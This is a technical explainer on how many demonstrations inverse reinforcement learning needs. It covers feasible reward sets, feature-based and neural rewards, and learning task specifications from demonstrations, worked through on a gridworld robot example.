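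With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates, even when the dataset is small. Any reward in PIRLO's smaller set makes the expert exactly optimal. With a small dataset, that set may contain almost no useful rewards, which is why the theorem for PIRLO also guarantees accuracy. Someone who already has a reward from another method can use PIRLO to classify it as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on highway driving data with rewards that people can interpret.

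PIRLO's guarantee adds a term of order H⁶/ρ to the bound, where ρ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy makes any of the expert's moves. For the wandering policy on the grid, with ρ = 1%, this term is about 88 times the main one. Lazzati and colleagues prove no lower bound for the offline setting, so it isn't known whether this many trajectories are necessary.

### When the only file contains demonstrations

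Many users have only the expert's demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if a deterministic expert produced all the data, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as high an *immediate* reward as any alternative, in every state the expert visits. This is because an unobserved action might lead to the same next state as the expert's. Both actions would then have the same future rewards, so the expert's could be optimal only if its immediate reward were at least as high.

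This rules out many natural explanations. Suppose the robot wades through water because that is the quickest way to the charger. A reward with a small penalty for getting wet and a large bonus for charging explains this well, but it gives the expert's move a lower immediate reward than staying dry. A learner with only demonstrations can't be certain that this reward is feasible. It can be certain of a reward that gives 0 to each move the expert was seen to make and −1 to every other move. That reward makes the expert optimal, but it only restates the demonstrations. As Lazzati and colleagues observe, IRL then comes close to behavioural cloning and has the same limitations.

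Environment samples solve this problem, but more demonstrations don't. Once the learner knows where an alternative move leads, and that the expert's move leads somewhere different, the sub-feasible set contains reward functions that give the alternative a higher immediate reward. If the transition probabilities are known everywhere, as with an accurate simulator or a grid with known rules, the feasible set from the starting states depends only on the expert's moves in the states it visits. The number of demonstrations needed then depends, again, on how often the expert visits the rarest of those states.

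### A guarantee for planning with the reward

Zhao and colleagues instead want a reward that an agent can maximise without losing much. Their dataset contains K trajectories from a behaviour policy, with an expert label at every step. The label is either an action drawn from the expert's policy or a yes-or-no answer to whether the expert might have taken the recorded action. If the expert's policy is also the behaviour policy, the trajectories are ordinary demonstrations and need no extra labels.

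In the formula for feasible rewards from the first section, each choice of the values V and the penalties A produces one reward. Zhao and colleagues estimate this formula, so each choice has a true reward and an estimated one. They compare the evaluated policy's expected remaining reward under the two, averaged over the states this policy visits. An error on a tile that the policy enters in one episode out of a thousand therefore has little effect on the comparison.

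Their algorithm also uses pessimism, but applies it to individual entries of the reward. It subtracts a penalty from each entry, and this penalty is large where the data contain few visits and can reach the order of H where they contain none. With high probability, every estimated entry is then no higher than the true one. Without the penalty, the estimated reward for a tile missing from the data might be too high, and an agent that maximised the estimate would go straight to that tile.

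This protects performance. Suppose a policy π is optimal under the true reward, and the estimate understates its total by at most ε. An agent that maximises the estimated reward finds a policy with an estimated total at least as high as π's, and therefore at most ε below the true optimum. That policy's true total can't be lower than its estimated total, so the agent loses at most ε.

For small ε, the number of trajectories that suffices is of order

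H⁴ · S · C\* · log N / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. One factor of H disappears when the evaluated policy is the expert's. The quantity log N measures how many different choices of V the guarantee has to cover at once. It is of order S if V can be anything. If the user cares about only 1,000 candidates, it is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and it can also be small when all the candidates are combinations of a few patterns. Restricting the form of the reward can therefore save data here.

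The factor S cancels the S in the denominator of C\*, which is the sum of the coverage ratios divided by HS. S × C\* is therefore that sum divided by H. If the expert follows one fixed route and supplies the data, this product is 15/15 = 1, whether the grid has 64 tiles or 64,000. If the data come from someone who follows that route in only a tenth of episodes, the product is 10.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H² · S · C\* · min(S, A) / ε² for a guarantee that covers every V. When there are at least as many actions as states, it matches the upper bound except for factors of H and logarithms. On the grid, with four actions, the bounds differ by a factor of about 3,600 before constants. The hard problems in the proof share an expert policy and differ only in their transitions, so the difficulty lies in learning the environment, as it does in the lower bounds for learners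 that can query any state. If the learner already knows the transitions, the part of the error that produces the 1/ε² term vanishes.

Lazzati and colleagues object that Zhao and colleagues keep the old feasible set, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state, and so can guarantee only near-optimality when coverage is partial. This matters to someone who wants a reward that is certainly consistent with the expert, but less to someone who will only plan with the reward, since a small loss is then usually acceptable and errors in states that a good policy never visits do no harm.

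### Using the reward in another environment

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues consider a new environment with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The learned reward carries over if some near-optimal policy in the new environment mostly makes moves that the old data cover. Formally, for every state, action and time step,

d(s, a) under that policy in the new environment ≤ C · d(s, a) under the behaviour policy in the old one.

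On the order of H⁴ · S · A · C · log N / ε² trajectories then suffice. Suppose a new wall blocks the robot's usual corridor, and the best route now runs through another corridor that 5% of the recorded trajectories used. C is then at least 20. If no trajectory used that corridor, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. So even many demonstrations of the best behaviour in the old environment can be poor data for the new one.

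Good coverage isn't sufficient either, because the guarantee applies to each choice of V and A separately and doesn't identify which choice is the expert's. Suppose V is 1 on a tile s at every time step and 0 on all other tiles, with no penalties. Going east from s to the next tile gives a reward of 1 − 0 = 1, and stepping back onto s gives 0 − 1 = −1. This is potential shaping, so all behaviour gets the same total reward in the old environment and the reward is feasible. Suppose a wall is then added on the east side of s. A robot that keeps walking into the wall stays on s and receives 1 each time, or 15 in an episode, and an accurate estimate of this reward would have the same fault.

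When the new environment has its own expert, Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every reward that explains the old expert also explains the new one. They expect this to hold approximately when the two environments are very close, but adding a wall across the main route is too large a change for that. Demonstrations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

### Which goals need broad coverage

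Whether a goal needs broad coverage depends on whether the data have to reveal the expert's choices or the environment's transitions.

| Goal | Where the learner must know the expert's moves | Where it must know the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards that make the expert optimal in every state | Every state | Every state and action |
| All rewards that make the expert optimal from the start | States the expert visits | Every state and action reachable from the start |
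| The sub-feasible and super-feasible sets | States the expert visits | Wherever the behaviour policy goes |
| One reward, of any kind, that makes the expert optimal | States the expert visits | Nowhere |
| Performance close to the expert's in the same environment | States the expert visits often | States the expert visits often |
| Good performance in a changed environment | States that a good policy visits there | The same states, in the original environment |

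Only the goal in the top row requires *demonstrations* across the whole state space, so per-state rewards don't always need such demonstrations. The goal in the second row still requires broad coverage, but a simulator or a robot moving at random can supply it. The goal in the last row also requires the user to pick a suitable reward from those that fit, which coverage can't ensure.

A learner can perform nearly as well as the expert even if the demonstrations miss some of the states the expert visits. With 50 demonstrations, the chance of never seeing a state that 1% of trajectories visit is about 60%. But episode totals on the grid range from −15 to 15, so even the worst behaviour after reaching that state lowers the total by at most 30 in one episode out of a hundred, or 0.3 per episode on average. A learner that must recover the expert's move in that state needs about 299 demonstrations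 to have a 95% chance of seeing it, while one that can accept the loss may need far fewer.

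## Theoretical bounds when the reward is a weighted sum of features

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, states can share weights. In a grid world, for example, one weight can apply to every red tile. Some guarantees on how many demonstrations are needed then depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. Others still depend on the number of states, including those for recovering the feasible set, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's behaviour optimal.

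### Matching average feature counts

Abbeel and Ng write the reward of a state s as w · φ(s). Here φ(s) lists k features with values between 0 and 1, and w contains the unknown weights, whose absolute values sum to at most 1. They discount later rewards by γ per step and summarise a policy π by its feature expectations,

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

On the grid, the four entries of μ(π) are the average discounted times that the policy spends on each colour. The policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), so two policies with equal feature expectations have the same expected total reward under every choice of weights, even if they visit different tiles.

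Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations and μ the learner's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their totals differ by

|w · μ − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ‖μ − μ_E‖₂,

because ‖w‖₂ is at most the sum of the absolute weights, which is at most 1. Suppose the expert's counts for yellow, blue, red and brown are 6, 1, 0 and 0.5, and the learner's are 5.8, 1.1, 0 and 0.5. The distance is √(0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.22, so the learner loses at most 0.22 whatever the weights are, and it doesn't have to find them.

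The algorithm approaches μ_E in rounds. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most ε. The result is a mixed policy that picks one of these policies at random at the start of each run. The rounds require planning but no further demonstrations, so the learner needs to know the transition probabilities or have a simulator.

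### From feature counts to demonstrations

The learner estimates μ_E by averaging over m demonstrations. Each discounted count lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent quantities strays from its expected value, gives

P(the average of one count is off by more than τ/(1 − γ)) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

With k features, the probability that any of the averages is off by this much is at most k times as large. Abbeel and Ng allow ε/2 for the estimation error and ε/2 for stopping early. The Euclidean distance stays below ε/2 if every count is accurate to within ε/(2√k), so they set τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k) and obtain

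m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states. For four colours, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it is 3,200 × 5.08, or about 16,200 demonstrations, whether the grid has 64 tiles or a million. Total discounted reward ranges from −10 to 10, so ε is 5% of the largest possible total. Each demonstration should also be about 51 steps long, so that cutting it off changes the total by at most 0.05.

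This number is very loose, partly because it relies on measuring the mismatch by Euclidean distance. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the loss is also at most the largest mismatch in any one count. Suppose the averages are all within ε/2 of the expert's true counts, and the learner picks the policy whose largest mismatch with the averages is smallest. The expert's own policy has a mismatch of at most ε/2 with the averages, so the chosen policy does too, and its mismatch with the true counts is at most ε. This argument removes the factor k in front of the logarithm and reduces 16,200 to about 4,060.

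Hoeffding's inequality also covers the worst case, in which a count is 0 in half the demonstrations and 10 in the other half, giving a standard deviation of 5. If the standard deviation is 1, a normal approximation gives about 100 demonstrations for the same accuracy. If the expert's route never varies, one demonstration is enough. In Abbeel and Ng's test on a 128×128 grid with 64 features, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert, while the theorem requires about 400,000 to guarantee a loss below 5% of the largest possible total.

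### The effect of adding features

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert. Their features lie between −1 and 1, and their weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The number of demonstrations that suffices is

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

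where ε′ is at most ε/3. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. Syed and Schapire believe that this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the improvement is in the proof, not in the way the learner uses the data.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire | Largest-mismatch argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,200 | 36,500 | 4,060 |
| 64 | 402,000 | 56,500 | 6,280 |
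| 1,000 | 8.5 million | 76,300 | 8,480 |

All entries use γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Syed and Schapire's bound requires more demonstrations when there are fewer than nine features because it divides ε by three, which multiplies the number of demonstrations by nine.

The row with 64 features includes a per-state reward for the grid, with one indicator for each tile. In the last column, the per-state reward requires only 55% more demonstrations than four colours do, but this comparison assumes that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1 in both cases. Suppose 20 tiles are red and each has a reward of −1. A single weight of −1 on the colour red meets this limit, however many tiles are red. With a separate weight for each tile, the absolute values sum to 20, so the reward has to be divided by 20. This shrinks a loss of 0.5 to 0.025 and multiplies the required number of demonstrations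 by 400, to about 2.5 million.

### Reward compatibility and CATY-IRL

Other learners test whether a particular reward explains the expert's behaviour. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, the final version of a 2024 paper by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, presents one such algorithm, CATY-IRL. It estimates reward compatibility, the gap between the best achievable total reward under a candidate reward function and the expert's total.

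CATY-IRL estimates the expert's total reward by averaging over the demonstrations. If three demonstrations have totals of 8, 9 and 10 under the candidate reward, the estimate is 9. The algorithm estimates the best achievable total separately, by exploring the environment and then planning. If that total is 9.5, the gap is 0.5. The algorithm accepts the candidate reward if the gap is below a threshold that the user picks.

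The guarantee requires the estimated gap to be within ε of the true one for every candidate reward at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations that suffices is

- H³SA/ε² for rewards with a free number for each state, action and time step;
- H³d/ε² for rewards that are weighted sums of d features, with weights that may change over time.

On the grid with four colours, the first is 256/4 = 64 times the second.

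A short calculation explains the form of these rates. Suppose the reward has K free entries, each between −1 and 1, and each step of an episode collects at most one of them. The error in the expert's estimated total is a weighted sum of these entries, so it is largest when every entry is −1 or 1. There are 2ᴷ such rewards. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each gives

m ≥ (2H²/ε²) · (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

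The first kind of reward has K = HSA and the second has K = Hd, which gives the two rates. The H² factor comes from the range of the totals, and the remaining factor of H comes from letting the reward change at every step.

Exploration requires data in addition to the demonstrations. In tabular environments, the bound on the number of exploration episodes is the same for per-state and linear rewards, because reward features contain no information about where actions lead. The bound doesn't depend on S in linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. The colours on the grid can't serve as the features of a linear MDP, because a move from any red tile would then have the same probability of reaching a given next tile as a move from any other red tile.

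In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues extend the method to an expert whose loss relative to the best policy lies in a known interval, and the rates stay the same. They also give an algorithm for a fixed dataset, but only for tabular environments.

### Which saving comes from the goal, and which from the features

Judging rewards is a different goal from recovering the feasible set, so the move from "at least S expert queries" to H³d/ε² demonstrations combines two changes. The formula above separates them, and the table below applies it to a grid with known rules, H = 15, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The first row uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ) because the estimate for a single reward can be too high or too low. The other rows don't need this adjustment because their 2ᴷ rewards already include the negative of each reward.

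| Rewards to judge | Free entries | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, fixed in advance | 0 | 6,640 |
| All weights on four colours | 4 | 10,400 |
| The same, changing over time | 60 | 80,300 |
| One number per tile | 64 | 85,200 |
| One per tile, move and time step | 3,840 | 4.8 million |

For one fixed reward, the requirement depends on neither S nor d. It makes no difference whether that reward is a table or a weighted sum, because the learner only has to estimate one average. This saving comes entirely from the goal. (If the expert's totals under that reward have a standard deviation of 1, about 16 demonstrations are enough by the normal approximation.)

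Using features reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the guarantee has to cover every reward of a given form. The factor of 64 in the theorems corresponds to the difference between the third and fifth rows, where the ratio is about 60 because the term for δ doesn't shrink. If rewards can't change over time, using four colours instead of 64 tiles reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of only about eight.

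When the goal is to recover the whole feasible set, features don't remove the dependence on S. Even a single unknown weight can require an expert query in every state, because the features link the rewards of different states but not the expert's choices there. *Reward Compatibility* extends this result to suboptimal experts and several broader families of environments. If the features of the expert's action change only gradually between neighbouring states, the learner can query a set of well-spaced states and infer the rest. Lazzati and colleagues prove this but find it unsatisfactory, because the assumption is strong and the number of queries can still be very large.

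The new goal also admits some rewards that describe the expert poorly. If CATY-IRL uses ε as its threshold, it accepts every feasible reward with high probability, along with others whose true gap is at most 2ε. One example, with ε = 0.5, is a reward of 1/60 for each step on lava and zero elsewhere. No policy can collect more than 15/60 = 0.25, so the gap is at most 0.25 and the reward passes, even though an agent that maximised it would head for the lava. Measuring the gap in reward units favours small rewards, and Lazzati and colleagues give a multiplicative definition as an alternative. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, by contrast, applies to the performance of the learned policy.

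### A deterministic expert

The factor of 64 also assumes that the expert may choose actions at random. For a deterministic expert and per-state rewards, Lazzati and colleagues cite a faster rate based on *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The final version of Lazzati and colleagues' paper gives this rate as S · H^(3/2) · log(1/δ)/ε².

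The exponent of ε appears to be a misprint. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the 2023 rate as H^(3/2) · S/ε, without the square. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Adversarial Imitation Learning with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021) had already stated the same rate for known transitions. The printed upper bound is still valid for ε below 1, but weaker.

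A rate of 1/ε is possible because one visit to a state reveals a deterministic expert's move there. If the learner also knows where moves lead, it can calculate how often the expert takes routes that pass only through states in the demonstrations, instead of estimating this from the demonstrations. The remaining error comes from routes that pass through other states.

On the grid with ε = 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate for per-state rewards, H^(3/2) · S/ε, is about 7,400, while the rate for linear rewards, H³d/ε², is 54,000. Learning weights for four colours is therefore not proven to need fewer demonstrations here than learning a separate reward for each tile. The learner can also use the per-state method for weighted colours, since they are a special case of per-state rewards. The linear rate is smaller only above about 465 tiles, and this crossover is rough because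 both rates are upper bounds with unknown constants.

### What the features cost

A weighted sum can be too restrictive to explain the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with two states, two actions and a single feature, where the expert takes the first action in both states. If the feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second in both states, any non-negative weight fits. If the values are swapped in the second state, the first state requires a weight of at least zero and the second a weight of at most zero. The weight must then be zero, and a zero reward is consistent with any expert's behaviour.

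The same thing can happen on the grid. Suppose the robot wades through water in one place and goes around it in another, and in each place the two routes have the same length and otherwise cross the same colours. Both choices are optimal only if the weight on blue is zero. The robot may have gone around because the water is deeper in the second place, but depth isn't among the features, and more demonstrations can't add it.

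Proposition 3.1 of Lazzati and colleagues generalises this result. At each time step, the features of the expert's actions across all the states it visits form one group, and the features of the actions it rejects in those states form another. If no hyperplane separates the two groups at any time step, then by the proposition only the zero reward is feasible.

This claim is too strong as stated, because optimality only compares actions within the same state. For example, in a one-step problem with a single feature, the expert's action might have value 0.4 and the alternative 0.1 in one state, while in another state the values are 0.9 and 0.6. No threshold separates the expert's values from the alternatives' values, yet a weight of 1 makes the expert optimal in both states. In one-step problems, the correct condition is that no non-zero reward of the given form ranks the expert's action at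 least as high as the alternatives in every state.

Features that are only slightly wrong do limited damage. Abbeel and Ng note that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum by a small amount in each state, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference. Syed and Schapire's theorem makes the cost explicit. If ε_R is the largest difference under the best weights, then

ε′ ≤ (ε − 2ε_R/(1 − γ)) / 3,

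leaving out errors from planning and from cutting the demonstrations short. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, a difference of 0.01 raises the requirement for four features from 36,500 to about 101,000 demonstrations. At 0.025 the numerator is zero, and no number of demonstrations gives the guarantee.

These bounds also don't count the effort of supplying the features, and much can depend on which features are supplied. For example, no weights on the four colours can express the rule about drying off before charging, but a feature for "charging while wet" would make it easy to express. Abbeel and Ng leave the automatic construction and selection of features as an open problem.

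The choice of features can replace demonstrations. Syed and Schapire tell their learner whether each feature is good or bad, which sometimes lets it outperform a poor expert. They also describe a version that uses no demonstrations and finds the policy with the best worst-case result over the possible weights. When a learner needs few demonstrations, the designer may therefore have already supplied much of the information about the task.

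### Neural-network rewards

A neural network can learn its own combinations of the inputs, so the designer has less to specify. The network from the first section has 193 weights but can give the tiles at most five different values, so its rewards are weighted sums of five indicators. If its outputs lie between −1 and 1, the formula for K entries gives about 11,600 demonstrations with K = 5.

Counting the weights gives a much larger number of demonstrations. If each weight takes 16 bits, there are at most 2³⁰⁸⁸ different networks, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of them gives about 3.9 million for the same accuracy.

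On a grid with 64 tiles, a table with 64 entries can represent any reward that depends only on the tile. The 85,200 demonstrations that are enough for the table are therefore also enough for a network of any size that computes such a reward. This argument doesn't give a useful bound for a network that takes camera images as input, because a table with an entry for every possible image would be enormous. The bound must instead be based on how many meaningfully different rewards the network can produce, which depends on its architecture and any limits on its weights.

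*Reward Compatibility* gives two conditions under which CATY-IRL works for other classes of reward and environment. Exploration must produce an accurate estimate of the highest achievable total reward for every reward function considered, and a reasonable number of demonstrations must be enough to estimate the expert's total reward accurately for each one. Lazzati and colleagues derive sample complexities for tabular and linear cases, but the conditions alone don't give the sample complexity for a particular neural network.

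Most of the related guarantees come from adversarial imitation learning, where the learner alternates between finding a reward that distinguishes its behaviour from the expert's and improving its policy under that reward. Xu and colleagues' 2023 paper includes an extension to function approximation in which the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states. The 2025 paper on second-order guarantees lists a rate of H²d/ε² for linear MDPs, from work published in 2024, and a rate of H³d²/ε² for linear mixture MDPs, whose transition probabilities are weighted combinations of known models.

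Theorists have also proved polynomial bounds for general function classes, which can include neural networks. These results bound the learned policy's performance, so they don't imply that the network has recovered the expert's reward. For estimating the feasible set, the lower bound of S expert queries for linear MDPs also applies to any class of problems that contains all linear MDPs.

A bound on the number of demonstrations also does not guarantee that training will succeed. Abbeel and Ng's search over weights is a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve. Searching over a neural network's weights is generally non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor reward even when the demonstrations contain enough information to rule it out.

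## Theory of learning a task specification from demonstrations

A specification accepts or rejects a whole trajectory, so it can express the rule that a wet robot must dry off before it charges, which no set of reward weights on the four colours can express. But an expert who performs the task correctly demonstrates only trajectories that the rule accepts, and many other rules accept the same trajectories.

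### The drying rule as a formula and as an automaton

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues build their formulas from three temporal operators. H a means that a has held at every step so far, P a means that a has held at least once, and a S b ("a since b") means that a has held at every step after the last b. In this notation the drying rule is

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

Whenever the robot is on a yellow tile after having been in water, it must have visited a brown tile since it last touched water. The full task also requires H ¬red (never touch lava) and P yellow (reach a charger).

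A finite automaton expresses the same rule with a fixed set of internal states. It starts in "dry" and changes state according to the colour of each tile the robot enters:

| Current state | Blue tile | Brown tile | Yellow tile | Red or plain tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Wet | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| Wet | Wet | Dry | Failed | Wet |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The automaton accepts every run that doesn't end in "failed". It needs three states, rather than the four that two bits of memory would allow, because once the robot has charged while wet, it no longer matters whether it is still wet.

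### Why per-state rewards need memory

Even a reward with a separate number for every tile, move and time step can't reproduce this rule. Suppose two routes lead to the same tile at the same time, one through water and one over dry ground. From that tile, the robot can go straight to a charger or cross a brown tile first. Let w and d be the total rewards of the wet and dry first halves, and c and b the totals of the direct and brown second halves. Then

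(w + b) + (d + c) = (w + c) + (d + b).

The rule accepts both runs on the left. On the right, it rejects the first run, in which the robot charges while wet, and accepts the second. If accepted runs are worth 1 and rejected runs 0, the equation becomes 2 = 1. A per-state reward also ranks the two second halves in the same order whether the robot is wet or dry, so it can't make the robot prefer the detour only when wet.

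Adding the automaton's state to the robot's state removes the contradiction. The reward can then be −1 when a wet robot steps onto a yellow tile and 0 otherwise. But the table grows from 64 entries to 192. Recovering the feasible set may take up to 192 expert queries instead of 64, because the expert may move differently on the same tile when wet.

This remedy requires the designer to know which memory to add. Recording which colours the robot has visited makes the table 16 times larger and still isn't enough, because the record is the same for a robot that dried off and one that dried off and then got wet again. A complete record of the colours in order is enough for any rule about colours, but with five kinds of tile there are 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, possible records after 14 steps.

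### The likelihood of a demonstration

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to rank rules that accept the same demonstrations. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the true specification with probability p and is otherwise as random as possible.

Let q be the specification's random satisfaction rate, the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy it. Under random actions, the accepted runs have total probability q. The demonstrator raises this total to p, and maximum entropy gives no reason to favour one accepted run over another, so the probability of every accepted run rises by the same factor. This gives

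P(run) = P(run under random actions) × p/q if the specification accepts the run,

P(run) = P(run under random actions) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it rejects the run.

A demonstration's probability under random actions is the same for every candidate specification, so it cancels when the learner compares them. If the demonstrator is perfect, p = 1, so each accepted demonstration multiplies a candidate's likelihood by 1/q, and a single rejected one reduces it to zero.

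Suppose the demonstrations all avoid lava and reach a charger, and random actions satisfy "avoid lava" 40% of the time, "reach a charger" 20% and both together 5%:

| Candidate | Factor after one demonstration | Factor after five |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid lava | 2.5 | 98 |
| Reach a charger | 5 | 3,125 |
| Both | 20 | 3.2 million |

If the three specifications are equally probable beforehand, the probability that the task is both to reach the charger and to avoid lava is 73% after one demonstration and 99.9% after five. A robot whose only task was to reach the charger would probably have touched lava at least once in five runs.

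When the demonstrator makes mistakes, the learner can estimate p for each candidate as the share of demonstrations that the candidate accepts. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues then score a candidate after n demonstrations by

exp(n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]),

and set the score to zero if p is below q. Without this last condition, a rule and its opposite would get the same score. If one of the five demonstrations clips a lava tile on the way to the charger, the score of "both" falls from 3.2 million to about 13,800. Its lead over "reach a charger" shrinks from a factor of 1,024 to 4.4.

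The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, it is only an approximation, because it raises the probability of lucky outcomes as well as good choices. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) correct this by using a version of maximum entropy in which the expert controls only its actions.

### How many demonstrations single out one of 930 rules

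We can use the likelihood to calculate how many demonstrations are enough. If the demonstrator is perfect and all 930 candidates from the first section are equally probable at the start, this number depends mainly on whether the 929 wrong candidates are too weak or too strict.

A rival that is too weak accepts everything the true rule accepts, and more. No correct demonstration can contradict it. But if random actions satisfy it k times as often as they satisfy the true rule, each demonstration improves the odds of the true rule against it by a factor of k. If all 929 rivals are of this kind, the true rule's probability after n demonstrations is

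1 / (1 + 929 · k⁻ⁿ).

This reaches 95% when kⁿ ≥ 929 × 19, or n ≥ 9.78 / ln k. The table gives results for 930 candidates and for a million.

| How much more often random actions satisfy each rival | 930 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 demonstrations | 8 |
| 2 times | 15 | 25 |
| 1.1 times | 103 | 176 |

The number of candidate specifications matters little because the number of demonstrations needed grows only with its logarithm. Singling out one of 930 candidates takes just under 10 bits, plus about 4 more for 95% confidence. Each demonstration provides log₂ k bits against a weak rival, which is 3.3 bits for k = 10 but only 0.14 for k = 1.1.

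k is likely to be close to 1 for prohibitions that random behaviour rarely breaks. In the test by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the robot was given the requirements to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn only the drying rule. Suppose that one in eleven random runs that meet the given requirements breaks the drying rule. Leaving the rule out makes the specification 1.1 times as easy to satisfy. If the specification without the rule is the only rival left, 31 demonstrations give 95% confidence. The 103 in the table applies when all 929 rivals are equally close.

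An overly strict rival rule rejects some runs that the true rule accepts, and it is eliminated when a demonstration violates it. Suppose each demonstration violates any given strict rival with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of the 929 strict rivals remains after n demonstrations is at most 929 × 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 45.

Under the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations favour a rule stricter than the true one until one of them breaks it. Suppose each demonstration has a 0.2 probability of breaking the stricter rule. Random behaviour then satisfies that rule 80% as often as the true rule, so each demonstration that satisfies it multiplies its odds against the true rule by 1/0.8 = 1.25. There is about an 11% chance that ten demonstrations all satisfy the stricter rule, and if they do, it is 9.3 times as probable as the true rule.

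These counts also depend on the expert choosing among accepted runs as the model predicts. If a real expert always keeps to dry ground out of habit, "never touch water" fits every demonstration and becomes steadily more probable than the drying rule. The likelihood depends only on whether a candidate accepts a run, so a run that passes through water and then over a brown tile supports the drying rule as much as a run that stays dry. The run through water also eliminates "never touch water".

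### Learning from successes only

A demonstration by a perfect expert is a positive example of a language, which is the term in theoretical computer science for a set of accepted sequences. Gold's theorem (E. Mark Gold, 1967) shows that positive examples alone may never be enough to identify the language. The learner sees an endless list in which every accepted sequence eventually appears, in any order and with any repetitions, and guesses the language after each example. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and stops changing. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

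Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite language, and let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the sequences of an infinite language. An opponent shows x₁ repeatedly until the learner guesses {x₁}. It then adds x₂ and continues until the learner guesses {x₁, x₂}, and so on. The opponent eventually shows every sequence of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

The languages that finite automata accept form such a class, since they include every finite language and many infinite ones. "Reach a charger eventually" is an infinite language if runs can have any length. Demonstrations of 3, 5 and 7 steps fit it, but they fit "reach a charger within 7 steps" equally well, and a longer demonstration would only raise the step limit.

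The theorem doesn't apply to the list of 930 candidates, because a learner can identify any finite class of languages from positive examples in the limit. It doesn't strictly apply to the grid either, because a 15-step episode allows only finitely many runs. But identification can still take many demonstrations. If any set of runs may be the true rule, the learner can't be sure that a run is acceptable until a demonstration shows it. A rule that accepts 1% of the 1.07 billion action sequences would then take at least 10.7 million demonstrations to identify.

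A lack of failed runs also makes learning harder for methods that learn automata from an agent's own experience. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes that an agent may collect successful runs along only one path and so lack the unfinished runs and dead ends it needs to learn the intermediate states and alternative routes.

### A preference for short descriptions

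The maximum-entropy likelihood avoids part of Gold's problem because it treats the demonstrations as random draws instead of a list chosen by an adversary. If the true rule were weak, the expert would sometimes show runs that a stricter rule rejects, so the absence of such runs is evidence for the stricter rule. However, the likelihood alone favours memorisation. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when one rule implies another and both accept the same demonstrations, the stricter one has at least as high a likelihood, and the strictest rule that accepts the demonstrations accepts no other runs.

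A prior that favours short descriptions counters this. The 2021 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues considers every finite automaton over the given colours, an infinite class, and minimises

−ln P(demonstrations | rule) + length of the rule's description.

The two terms are easier to compare in bits. Each move on the grid takes 2 bits to record, so a list of n runs of 15 steps each takes 30n bits. A rule that accepts only these n runs gains 30 − log₂ n bits of likelihood per demonstration over a rule that accepts everything. Its total gain over the n demonstrations therefore never exceeds the 30n bits needed to write the rule down.

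The rule "avoid lava and reach a charger" needs an automaton with three states and three transitions, not counting transitions from a state to itself. Each transition takes 2 bits for its origin, 2 for its destination and 2 for the colour. With one more bit per state to mark which states accept, the description takes 21 bits, ignoring a few for the number of states. If random actions satisfy the rule 5% of the time, each demonstration gains log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so five demonstrations gain about 21.6 bits, slightly more than the description takes.

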